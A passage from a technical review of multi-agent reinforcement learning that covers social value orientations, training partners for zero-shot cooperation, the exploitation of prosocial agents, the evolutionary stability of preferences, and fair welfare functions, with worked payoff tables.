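The test partners come from Melting Pot, which has ten scenarios for each two-player game. Some partners always cooperate or always defect, and one cooperates three times and then defects for good. In six of the ten scenarios, the partner reacts to the agent, for example by copying its last move (tit-for-tat) or by defecting for the rest of the episode once the agent has defected (grim). Externality Mushrooms has four scenarios, in which one or two copies of the agent join a group of cooperators or defectors.

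### The bots differed, but the scores barely did

Across 500 interactions per game, the four selfish bots carried similar mixtures of red and green items, while the SVO bots' mixtures differed clearly. Bots with higher angles cooperated more. (The text has the ratio of red to green rising with the angle, which must be an error for green to red.) In Externality Mushrooms, bots with low angles ate the red mushrooms that reward only the eater, and even orange ones, which reduce the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroy red mushrooms. Bots with high angles ate more of the kinds that reward others.

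To compare results across games, Madhushani and colleagues rescaled the returns in each scenario so that the best agent scored 1 and the worst 0, then averaged over the scenarios. An agent that acted at random came last everywhere, and agents trained directly on the test partners scored between 0.900 and 1.000. The table also shows fictitious co-play, a variant in which the new agent trains against early and half-trained versions of the bots as well as the final ones.

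| Game | SVO bots | Selfish bots | SVO bots, with earlier versions | Selfish bots, with earlier versions | Selfish agent, steps 2 and 3 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.660 |

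Training against SVO bots gave the best result only in the Stag Hunt, where its lead over training against selfish bots was 0.020. Since the score averages ten scenarios, a gain of 0.2 in one of them would produce that lead. In Externality Mushrooms the lead was 0.007. The paper's table has no error bars, and three seeds are too few to establish differences this small.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results give a rough idea of the noise. All the best-response agents learned to defect against every test partner, so they should have scored about the same, but those trained against selfish bots scored 0.039 higher. Madhushani and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. This gap is twice as large as the one in the Stag Hunt.

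In Externality Mushrooms, the skill of the training partners mattered far more than their orientation. Adding earlier versions of the bots to the training partners raised the score by 0.145 for SVO bots and by 0.234 for selfish ones. But in the two-player games, adding earlier versions of the SVO bots lowered the score every time.

### Why variety helps in one game and not another

The agents' behaviour is better evidence than the scores. In the Stag Hunt, selfish bots learned to forage, and an agent trained against them learned to forage with everyone. The SVO bots included both hunters and foragers. An agent trained against them did better by telling the two apart and learned to cooperate mostly with partners that cooperated.

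It also occasionally cooperated with partners that always defected. Madhushani and colleagues write that this loses nothing, but under their payoffs an agent that hunts while its partner forages earns 0 instead of the 2 it would get by foraging. These mistakes probably cancelled part of the gain.

In Chicken, training against SVO bots again taught the agent to adapt, by cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators. It still scored lower than an agent that was trained against selfish bots and didn't adapt. Against a partner that cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2 + p on average and defecting earns 5p, so cooperating is better when p is below one half. Some test partners cooperated about 40% of the time, and the agent trained against selfish bots cooperated with them more often than the other agent did. The agent trained against SVO bots did better with partners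 that always cooperated, but most scenarios featured partners that tended to defect, so a different set of partners could have reversed the ranking.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every bot either cooperated or defected regardless of what its partner did. Defecting is the best response to both kinds of bot, so the agent had no reason to tell them apart. Defecting lowered its score when it met partners that react to its moves. Over ten interactions with a tit-for-tat player, an agent that always defects scores 14, while one that always cooperates scores 30.

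The bots' angles explain why they didn't react to their partners. By the earlier thresholds, an agent with the angle form of SVO cooperates with a defector if its angle is above 14.0°, and with a cooperator if its angle is above 33.7°. All four bots had angles outside the range between these thresholds, so each had one action that was best whatever its partner did. An angle inside the range would make a bot cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, so no angle makes matching the partner the best choice in a single interaction. The reward-angle penalty does, given a 45° target and a large enough weight. The agent might have learned more from bots trained with that penalty, but the experiment didn't test this.

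Agents can also train with partners that react directly to them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a mixed pool of other learning agents and simple opponents, each of which followed a table of responses. Agents trained against randomly generated tables learned to identify an opponent and switch to the best response within the episode, without changing their network weights. Under two learning algorithms, agents from the mixed pool ended up cooperating with each other.

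The proposed explanation is that an agent trained against a partner that adapts within the episode learns to extort it, pressing it into concessions, and that two extortionate agents then push each other towards cooperation. An agent trained only against one other learner never has to identify its opponent, and diverse opponents were critical for cooperation in the experiment. To cooperate, these agents needed partners whose behaviour was useful to learn, but no concern for others.

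### Does a more diverse population generalise better?

Training more agents can also produce variety. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained populations of different sizes in four games, then mixed agents from separate populations. In HarvestPatch, for example, one agent from the first population joined five from the second. The researchers measured diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen agents take different actions in the same situation. Diversity rose with population size in all four games, but performance with strangers rose in only two.

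| Agents in the population | HarvestPatch (reward) | Traffic Navigation (reward) | Overcooked (reward) | Capture the Flag (Elo rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.6 | 56.8 | 199.5 | 751 |
| 2 | 190.5 | 55.7 | 263.6 | 936 |
| 4 | 186.7 | 57.5 | 281.1 | 1042 |
| 8 | 184.2 | 58.8 | 302.9 | 1123 |

In Overcooked, two players divide the work of cooking and delivering soup for a shared reward. In Capture the Flag, teams of two compete. HarvestPatch is the only social dilemma of the four. In it, agents that had trained only with copies of themselves did as well as agents from the most diverse populations. This may be because, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent earns more by eating apples freely whatever the others do, so meeting varied partners teaches it little. The researchers ran each HarvestPatch condition only five times, with a standard deviation of about 30, so they would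 probably have missed an effect smaller than a third of the average reward.

They also trained populations of four with social preferences in HarvestPatch. Populations with targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° had a diversity score of 0.37, compared with 0.30 both for populations in which every agent had a target of 45° and for populations with no social preference. Mixed orientations therefore produced different behaviour, but with no reported test with strangers, it is unclear whether that behaviour is useful for training.

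Recent studies disagree about how much training with diverse partners helps agents cooperate with strangers. *PopGen* (2026) finds that larger and more diverse training pools raise an Overcooked agent's reward with its worst unfamiliar partner. Agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play earned nothing with their worst partners. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most behaviourally diverse of the Overcooked populations they compared, but it led to worse coordination with strangers. They found that a population helps more if it teaches the agent to infer what its partner is doing.

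*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that a single agent trained against a whole pool of partners often settles on one compromise policy for all of them, and that learning to adapt gets harder as the pool grows. The paper proposes grouping similar partners, training a specialist for each group, and having the agent choose a specialist after inferring the new partner's intentions. A designer who trains against SVO bots could likewise train one specialist for cooperative partners and another for selfish ones. This would still fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma if every bot acted the same way whatever the agent did, because all the specialists would defect.

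### People as the strangers

Bots are a convenient substitute for human partners, but an agent that scores well with bots may not do as well with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) includes a plan to test whether a set of agents ranks in the same order with people as with held-out bots, but the human study had not yet taken place.

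In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) recruited 501 people to play Coins with agents that had different social value orientations. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two agents had a target of 0° (selfish) and two had a target of 45°. One agent of each kind was made less competent by replacing half its actions with random ones. All four had trained in self-play, so they had not played with people before. The 45° agents had learned to leave the other player's coins alone, but the selfish agents had not.

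In the first two studies, each participant played twelve one-minute rounds, rated the agents and said which they preferred. In the third, 301 participants each played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play another round with that agent or alone. The choice affected their earnings, so it is harder to dismiss as politeness towards the experimenters.

People saw the 45° agents as much warmer and preferred them. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted preferences better than the participant's own score did, explaining 24% of the variation in the third study compared with 10% for scores. Each extra unit of warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant stayed with the agent. In the first two studies, people tended to prefer the agent that seemed less competent. They also liked the clumsy selfish agent better than the skilful one, probably because the clumsy one takes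 fewer of the other player's coins.

Some participants felt guilty about taking points from agents that were "too nice", while one wanted to delete a selfish agent from the game. So an agent's orientation affects whether people want to play with it again. A test that records only the agent's own return would not measure this. The study compared orientations, not training methods, so it doesn't show whether training with diverse partners prepares an agent to play with people.

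### Estimating a driver's orientation

An agent can also try to estimate a stranger's orientation during the encounter. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) does this for drivers. It models each driver as maximising the angle form of SVO. The reward function, which covers things like delay and comfort, is learned from recordings of traffic on a US highway. The method predicts how the driver would move for each candidate angle, and picks the angle whose prediction best fits the observed movement. An autonomous car can then predict whether the driver will leave a gap, and plan accordingly.

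They tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges, measuring error relative to a model that treats other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes:

| Model of the other driver | Relative error in predicted position |
|---|---|
| Obstacle keeping to its lane | 1.000 |
| Selfish player in a game | 0.947 |
| Player with the best fixed angle for that merge | 0.821 |
| Player with a continuously updated angle | 0.753 |

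The main published result is a 25% reduction in error. Some of that comes from modelling the drivers as players who respond to each other. Updating the social value orientation angle reduces error by about 20% compared with treating those players as selfish.

The estimated angle may not measure a lasting preference. In one merge, a driver's estimated angle was selfish at first, became more prosocial a few seconds later as the car dropped back to leave a gap, and returned to selfish once the other car had merged. Slider scores, by contrast, are fairly stable over years. Because the estimated angle can change from moment to moment, it can also reflect anything else the reward function leaves out, such as a driver's failure to notice the merging car.

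The estimate can also come late. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, it was unreliable until the two cars began to interact strongly, when the car was already competing for the gap. Schwarting and colleagues tested the car's own driving only in simulation. The recorded drivers couldn't react to it, so the 25% figure doesn't measure how people would respond to a car that drives this way.

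Merging drivers also looked more competitive than the drivers around them (p < 0.002), but a driver whose lane is ending has to push in whatever their preferences. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (Zhao, Sun and Wang, 2023) similarly found that drivers' estimated preferences varied with whether they were turning left or going straight. The paper suggests that drivers may make competitive moves strategically, to settle who goes first. A self-driving car that treated such a move as a sign of selfishness could misjudge what the driver would do next.

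## Measuring and limiting the exploitation of prosocial agents

In the zero-shot tests above, exploiting a generous partner counted as a success. For whoever built that partner, it is a loss.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, when one of two selfish players becomes an unconditional cooperator, the pair's total payoff rises from 2 to 5, but the cooperator's own payoff falls from 1 to 0.

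Now suppose that agents meet at random in a large population, where a share q always defects and the rest always cooperate. A cooperator averages 3(1−q) and a defector averages 5(1−q) + q, so a defector earns 2−q more on average.

| Share of defectors (q) | Cooperator's average | Defector's average | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 2.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.56 |

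Even with 80% defectors, the population earns more on average than one in which everybody defects, where the average is 1. But the cooperators earn only 0.6, and they earn less than 1 whenever defectors make up more than two thirds of the population. A designer who owns every agent may care only about the population average, but someone who sends one agent into a population that others built needs to know what that agent will earn. Researchers therefore have to report both the population average and the cooperators' earnings.

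The agent's own payoff should also be compared with a benchmark. At q = 0.5, a cooperator earns 0.5 more than it would in an all-selfish population, but 1.5 less than it would by defecting in its current population. Game theorists call the second kind of gap exploitability, the most a player could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) defines an Exploitability Welfare Frontier, the highest welfare a group can reach at each level of exploitability the designer will tolerate. In one experiment, allowing an exploitability of 0.1 instead of 0 raised welfare from 0.4 to 1.0.

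The Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar frontier. If both players defect, their total payoff is 2 and neither can gain by switching to cooperation. If a shared coin flip decides who cooperates and who defects, the total is 5, and a player who ignored the coin and always defected would gain 0.5 on average. If both cooperate, the total is 6, but each player could gain 2 by defecting. The coin flip therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement in the total, with a quarter of the incentive to defect.

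### Testing with selfish learners

In games like Harvest and Cleanup, researchers can measure both figures by putting selfish agents into a trained group:

1. Train the prosocial group, then record its collective return and each agent's extrinsic return.
2. Freeze the agents and replace one of them with a newcomer that learns from its own extrinsic reward, until its return stops rising.
3. Record the collective return, the newcomer's return and the average return of the remaining prosocial agents.
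4. Repeat with two or more newcomers, and compare each result with a group that was selfish from the start.

Selfish learners are a harder test than scripted defectors because they search for the group's weaknesses. In HarvestPatch, for example, a newcomer might learn to follow agents that never take the last apple in a patch and take that apple itself. The measured loss is still only a lower bound on the possible loss, since a better learner might take more.

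The returns have to be extrinsic, because an altruist's effective reward can rise when a newcomer takes its apples, which would make exploitation look like success. For the same reason, letting the prosocial agents continue to learn may not protect them. If the weight they place on the newcomer's reward stays the same, they may learn to serve the newcomer better.

### Whether concern for others survives selection

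Exploitation matters more if agents that earn less disappear. For programs, this happens when operators copy the agents that earn the most and drop the others. Economists have used the indirect evolutionary approach to study this kind of selection in people. In this approach, individuals inherit preferences instead of strategies. Each individual acts on its preferences, and its payoff in the original game determines how many descendants it has.

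Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through an example in which selfish individuals lose out to spiteful ones. Two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns

(10 + ky)x − x²

with k = −½, because the other's fishing shrinks the stock. Two selfish fishers each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Alger then introduces a few spiteful fishers, who value their own payoff minus half of the other's.

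The table also gives results from the same equations for altruists, who add half of the other's payoff to their own, and for a second game with k = +½. That game could be a joint project in which one person's effort makes the other's more productive.

| Game | Newcomer | Newcomer's payoff with a selfish partner | That partner's payoff | Payoff to each when two newcomers meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
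| Fishing (two selfish players earn 16.00 each) | Spiteful | 16.02 | 14.98 | 14.81 |
| Fishing | Altruistic | 15.46 | 17.12 | 16.53 |
| Joint project (two selfish players earn 44.44 each) | Spiteful | 43.08 | 41.62 | 40.82 |
| Joint project | Altruistic | 44.47 | 47.56 | 48.00 |

The spiteful fisher increases its effort to 4.52. Its selfish partner cuts back to 3.87, because fishing yields less when the stock is smaller, and the spiteful fisher benefits from that reduction. In the joint project, the altruist raises its effort from 6.67 to 7.59. This makes effort more worthwhile for its selfish partner, which raises its own from 6.67 to 6.90, and the altruist earns slightly more than a selfish player would have.

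The altruist still earns less than its partner. But selection depends on average earnings across the whole population, and while altruists are rare, selfish players mostly meet each other and earn 44.44. Altruists earn more on average however common they become, so in this game they would take over the population. The spiteful fishers earn more on average only while they make up less than about 13% of the population.

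Economists call efforts strategic complements when more effort by one player makes effort more worthwhile for the other, and strategic substitutes when it makes effort less worthwhile. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) found that this distinction determines whether selection favours altruism or self-interest. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bolle and Possajennikov extended Bester and Güth's model in 2000 to explain how spite can survive when each player's effort harms the other. Alger also cites a result by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel that in a broad class of games with smooth payoffs, some other preference can always invade a population of pure payoff-maximisers.

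All of these results assume that players can see each other's preferences. If the selfish fisher can't tell that its partner is spiteful, it keeps its effort at 4. The spiteful fisher then chooses 4.5 and earns 15.75, less than the 16 it would earn if it were selfish. An altruist whose preference is hidden likewise earns 43.75 in the joint project instead of 44.44. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when players meet at random and can't observe preferences, selection leads back to self-interest. The results also require preferences that are hard to fake, since a selfish player in the joint project would gain by passing for an altruist.

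Who meets whom can matter even when preferences are hidden. Return to the population of cooperators and defectors, and suppose that each agent meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Cooperators then earn more than defectors if

r > (2−q)/(4−q)

r has to be above 1/2 when defectors are rare, but only above 1/3 when cooperators are rare. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the population settles on a mixture, for example two thirds defectors when r is 0.4.

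Alger and Weibull showed in 2013 that, under such conditions, selection favours a preference that gives a weight of 1−r to the individual's own payoff and a weight of r to the payoff it would earn if its partner acted as it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with this preference cooperates with a cooperator if r is above 1/2 and with a defector if r is above 1/3, the same two thresholds. This preference differs from concern for the partner's reward because it doesn't depend on the partner's actual payoff.

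The evolution experiments in Cleanup and Harvest fit this theory, since grouping cooperators together kept cooperation alive there.

### Moral and selfish learners in one population

Agents in many settings can choose their partners, which might protect cooperators. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested this with populations of 16 agents. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game, picked one as a partner, and played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

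There were nine types of agent. The selfish type learned from the game payoffs, and the four prosocial types learned from moral rewards instead:

- The utilitarian type receives the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The norm-following type loses 5 when it defects against a partner that cooperated in its last game.
- The equality type receives more the closer the two payoffs are.
- The kind type receives 5 whenever it cooperates.

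The other four types had the opposite rewards, such as a bonus for defecting. Each population contained eight agents of one type and one of every other type, and the researchers ran each population 20 times.

Cooperation reached about 70% in the populations with a utilitarian or kind majority. In those populations, the lower of the two payoffs in a game averaged about 1.5, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 in most other populations. But prosocial agents generally earned less from the game than selfish and antisocial ones.

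The norm-following agents earned the least. Their reward penalised them only for defecting against a cooperator, so they learned to choose defectors as partners, with whom they couldn't break the norm. Their reward was zero whichever move they made against a defector, so they had no reason to protect themselves. They cooperated, and the defectors exploited them. Their moral reward was often high, so a designer who monitored only the effective reward would have thought these agents were doing well.

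Tennant and colleagues also looked at whether the moral agents changed how the selfish ones behaved. Selfish agents defected most of the time in most populations. With a utilitarian majority, their cooperation rate fell to about 10% by the second half of training, while with an equality-minded majority it stayed near 40%. With these payoffs, a utilitarian agent does best by cooperating whatever its partner does, so a selfish agent loses nothing by defecting against it. An equality-minded agent does best by matching its partner's move, which probably gave the selfish agents a reason to cooperate. But equality-minded agents are also rewarded for mutual defection, which produced equal payoffs in the equality-minded population as often as mutual cooperation did.

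The moral agents in this experiment ignored their own payoff except where the moral reward included it, so the results don't show how agents that give a small weight to others' payoffs would do. The researchers plan to study agents that combine moral and selfish motives.

In *Why Are We Moral?*, language-model agents that never retaliated became targets of similar exploitation, although the type that helps anyone often survived.

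### When a low weight is enough

One way to limit exploitation is to give an agent only the smallest weight that makes cooperation worthwhile. Whether this protects the agent from defectors depends on the payoffs. From the earlier formula, an agent should cooperate with a cooperator when

α > greed / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

Greed and fear, the two pressures to defect described at the start, are measured here in points. The condition for cooperating with a defector is the same, except that fear replaces greed.

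| Payoffs | Greed | Fear | α needed to cooperate with a cooperator | α needed to cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5, 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the first game, any weight that makes an agent cooperate with cooperators also makes it cooperate with defectors, so lowering the weight doesn't protect it. In the second game, an agent with an α of 0.3 cooperates if it expects its partner to cooperate and otherwise defects. A fixed weight can therefore make an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors only when fear is greater than greed. The agent also has to predict its partner's move, and it loses 2 points if it wrongly expects a defector to cooperate.

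### Making cooperation depend on the partner

Agents that meet repeatedly can base their behaviour on what their partner has done. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if strategies can depend on past moves. This table shows the total payoff over ten rounds, with per-round payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Strategy | Against a constant defector | Against a tit-for-tat player |
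|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat loses one point against a defector and keeps all the gains from cooperation with other tit-for-tat players. In a population of defectors and tit-for-tat players, the tit-for-tat players earn more on average once they exceed about 6% of the population. Unconditional cooperators earn less than defectors at any share of the population.

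*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) sets a similar standard for language-model agents. A robust agent stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative, and its strategy should give rational partners a reason to cooperate. The agent from Morri and colleagues that could temporarily turn hostile is one version of this.

Conditional strategies also have weaknesses. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they can keep punishing each other. When no defectors are around, tit-for-tat players earn the same as unconditional cooperators, so selection doesn't stop unconditional cooperators from spreading, and new defectors can then easily exploit them. Reciprocal rules are also harder to write down in games like Cleanup, because cooperating takes hundreds of actions and an agent may not see what the others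 are doing.

### Randomised uncertain social preferences

Agents may be able to learn reciprocity without a hand-written rule. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) changed the agents' social preferences in every training episode and hid part of that information from them. He argued that if agents see only cooperation in training, nothing guarantees how they will behave when they meet a defector.

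Each episode starts with a new matrix, whose rows show how much weight each agent puts on everyone's reward, including its own. The training program draws the matrix in three steps:

1. It divides the agents into groups by picking one of the possible sets of group sizes at random. For five agents there are seven, from one group of five to five agents on their own.
2. It draws a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of agents within a group, and for each agent's weight on itself. Agents in different groups put no weight on each other.
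3. It rescales each row to add up to 1. An agent that draws 0.9 for itself and 0.3 for its only partner ends up with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

Each agent sees every weight in the true matrix with random noise added, along with a number indicating how large that noise may be. The program draws the noise level separately for every agent and every weight, up to a maximum, so one agent might know almost exactly how much it and its partner care about each other while the partner has almost no idea.

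In the test, every agent cares only about itself and knows this. Training can produce this ordinary selfish game, so the researcher can test the agents in it without further learning.

Uncertainty about how much weight they place on a partner's reward gives agents a reason to watch what the partner does. Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, so in a single round an agent should always cooperate if its weight on the partner is above 1/3 and always defect if it is below. An agent that knows its weight doesn't need to look at its partner's move, but an agent that doesn't know can use the partner's behaviour as evidence of whether their interests align.

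In the direct reciprocity experiment, two agents played for ten rounds on average. Selfish agents learned to always defect, while agents trained with random preferences learned to cooperate with each other. These agents learned to cooperate faster when the maximum noise was higher, and they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator.

Reciprocity didn't emerge in every version of the training:

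| Training condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate noise and noise levels for each agent | Cooperation with strong reciprocity |
| Same noise levels, separate noise | Cooperation, but often with constant defectors too |
| Same noise levels and same noise | All agents defect |
| Nearly equal sharing within groups, no noise | Reciprocity never emerges |

In the last comparison, a policy counted as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against a defector than against a cooperator, which is a weak requirement for a game of about ten rounds. Training also worked much better when each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself.

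**Indirect reciprocity.** In a second test, two of three agents played in each round while the third watched. Baker kept the trained agent out of the game until the last round, then paired it with an agent that always defected or one that always cooperated, which it had only watched until then. The trained agent defected much more often against the defector. Selfish agents and agents trained without noise never learned to do this.

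A harder test was whether agents could track reputations. The trained agent first cooperated with a second trained agent, which then played against an agent that always defected. Finally, the first agent met both. It cooperated more with its former partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but was far from perfect. It learned this only with noise and frequent play against earlier versions.

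**Team formation.** In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents repeatedly choose partners from among themselves. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing, while agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode.

In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents must eat to stay alive, but there is only enough food for two. Agents trained with random preferences died less often and earned more on average than selfish ones. With noise, this improvement came at the expense of one agent, which suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two had teamed up to keep it from the food.

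Baker also tried the method on Cleanup and Harvest. The collective return was comparable with that of earlier methods. Noise made no difference in these environments, so random preferences alone were enough.

The experiments involved only small groups, and Baker expected larger ones to make credit assignment much harder. In Oasis, agents trained in fixed teams still did better, and learning took millions of episodes. Baker didn't compare the method directly with others on the same games. According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review, two of the four referees called the paper ground-breaking and two considered it not ready for publication.

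The tests of reciprocity also used partners that always cooperated or always defected. A selfish agent trained against frozen copies of Baker's agents might learn to cooperate just often enough to avoid punishment, or to defect in the last round. The experiments don't show how much it could gain that way.

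## Choosing a fair objective for the group

In Baker's Oasis experiment, the group's average return rose at the expense of one agent. Whether the group did better depends on how much that agent's losses count against the others' gains. A designer decides this by choosing a welfare function, which combines all the agents' returns into one number for training to maximise. A team reward implicitly makes this choice, because maximising the sum of rewards gives a point the same value whoever receives it.

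### Four welfare functions

Suppose that three agents can finish an episode with returns A (20, 4, 1), B (6, 6, 6) or C (10, 7, 5). Designers mostly use four rules to compare such outcomes:

- The sum adds up the returns.
- The minimum is the return of the worst-off agent.
- Nash welfare is the product of the returns, or their geometric mean, which ranks fixed outcomes in the same order.
- The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return. The weights here are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

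| Welfare function | A (20, 4, 1) | B (6, 6, 6) | C (10, 7, 5) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 25 | 18 | 22 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Nash welfare (product) | 80 | 216 | 350 | C |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 4.31 | 6 | 7.05 | C |
| Generalised Gini | 4.57 | 6 | 6.29 | C |

The rules differ in how much a rich agent can lose to help a poor one. Starting from A, the sum gives a point for the agent with 1 the same weight as a point for the agent with 20. The Gini function gives the poorer agent's point four times the weight, however large the gap between them. Nash welfare counts equal percentage changes equally, so the ratio depends on the gap and is 20 here. Under the minimum, any loss to the richest agent is acceptable if it helps the poorest, as long as the richest does not become the poorest.

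Other rules lie between these. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the generalised p-mean, which raises each return to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. It equals the average at p = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p goes to −∞. In the example, C is best for every p between about −4.9 and 0.75, so a designer may not need to settle on an exact p. The Gini function also ranges from the average, when the weights are equal, to the minimum, when all the weight is on the lowest return.

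### Testing a welfare function

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, require three properties of a welfare function:

- Efficiency means that if one agent gains and nobody loses, welfare rises.
- Impartiality means that swapping the agents' returns leaves welfare unchanged.
- Equity means that welfare rises when a better-off agent gives part of its return to a worse-off one, without falling below it. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle.

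All four rules are impartial, but the sum fails the equity test. If the first agent in A gives 3 points to the second, the returns become (17, 7, 1) and the sum stays at 25. Nash welfare rises from 80 to 119 and the Gini score from 4.57 to 5.

The minimum also stays the same after this transfer, because it depends only on the worst-off agent's return. It fails the efficiency test for the same reason, since (6, 6, 9) scores the same as (6, 6, 6). Designers can fix both problems by comparing the second-lowest returns when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on.

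The Gini function passes all three tests if its weights are positive and strictly decreasing. Nash welfare passes them when all returns are positive. If one agent's return is zero, the product is zero whatever the others get, as *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out, so helping the others does not increase it.

Negative returns are worse, because returns of −2 and −3 have the same product as 2 and 3. Returns can easily be negative in Harvest and Cleanup, where agents fine each other. A common fix is to add a constant to every return, but this can change the ranking. Adding 5 to every return in the example gives A a product of 1,350 and B a product of 1,331, although B's product was much larger before. The larger the constant, the more Nash welfare behaves like the sum.

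Mohamed and colleagues use an offset of 5, and their experiments show how much the choice of rule can matter. In Cleanup, the settings with the highest collective return produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The settings with the highest Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples, but their Nash welfare was 270 because the agents shared the apples more evenly. Results in Harvest were less encouraging, because the settings chosen for Nash welfare made some agents equal only by reducing their harvest to that of ordinary selfish learners.

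### Whether the units should matter

A welfare function may also have to combine rewards measured on different scales. If the first agent's rewards are counted in units a tenth the size, its returns become 200, 60 and 100 under A, B and C. Every Nash product is then ten times as large, so C is still best. But the Gini scores become 30.3 for A, 13.7 for B and 19.1 for C, so the Gini function now favours A even though the agents' actual outcomes haven't changed.

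Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the axiom that a comparison of two policies may depend only on the ratio of each agent's returns under them. They add efficiency, impartiality and a continuity condition, which says that if a policy's welfare lies between that of two others, some mixture of those two has the same welfare. They prove that only Nash welfare, and rules that rank policies identically, satisfy all four axioms. The minimum and the Gini function both violate the first axiom.

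The argument for Nash welfare depends largely on whether the agents' returns are comparable. If the agents belong to different companies that each invented a reward scale, ignoring the scale is sensible. If every return is a count of apples, a designer may want to compare the counts directly, and has less reason to accept the axiom that scale should be ignored.

Maximizing Nash welfare can also leave the worst-off agent with very little. Mandal and Gan prove that it guarantees each agent only 1/n of what that agent would get under the policy with the highest minimum, where n is the number of agents. Suppose one action gives four agents 1 each and the fifth almost nothing, while another gives all five 0.1. The policy with the highest minimum always takes the second action. The policy with the highest Nash welfare takes the first action about 78% of the time, which raises the average return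 of four agents eightfold, to about 0.8 each, but cuts the fifth agent's by more than three quarters, to about 0.022.

### Fair on average or fair every time

A policy's returns usually vary from one episode to the next, so the designer must also decide when to apply the welfare function. Welfare of expected returns averages each agent's return over episodes and then applies the function to the averages. Expected welfare applies the function to each episode and then averages the scores. For the sum, the two methods always agree. For the other rules they can rank policies in opposite orders, as these pairs of returns show:

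| What happens in each episode | Minimum of the expected returns | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10), at random | 5 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| (10, 5) or (5, 10), at random | 7.5 | 5 |
| Always (10, 5) | 5 | 5 |

A policy that always gives (4, 4) scores lower than one that randomly gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) under welfare of expected returns, but higher under expected welfare. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for expected welfare, because otherwise a policy could count as fair even though it is unfair in every episode. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of medical treatment, where each patient has only one episode, so a good average doesn't help a patient whose own outcome is bad.

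Siddique and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that optimising expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment because the welfare function is nonlinear. The last two rows of the table support this. Expected welfare is 5 for both policies, although under one of them the same agent is worse off every time. Averaging each agent's returns before computing welfare gives the two policies different scores.

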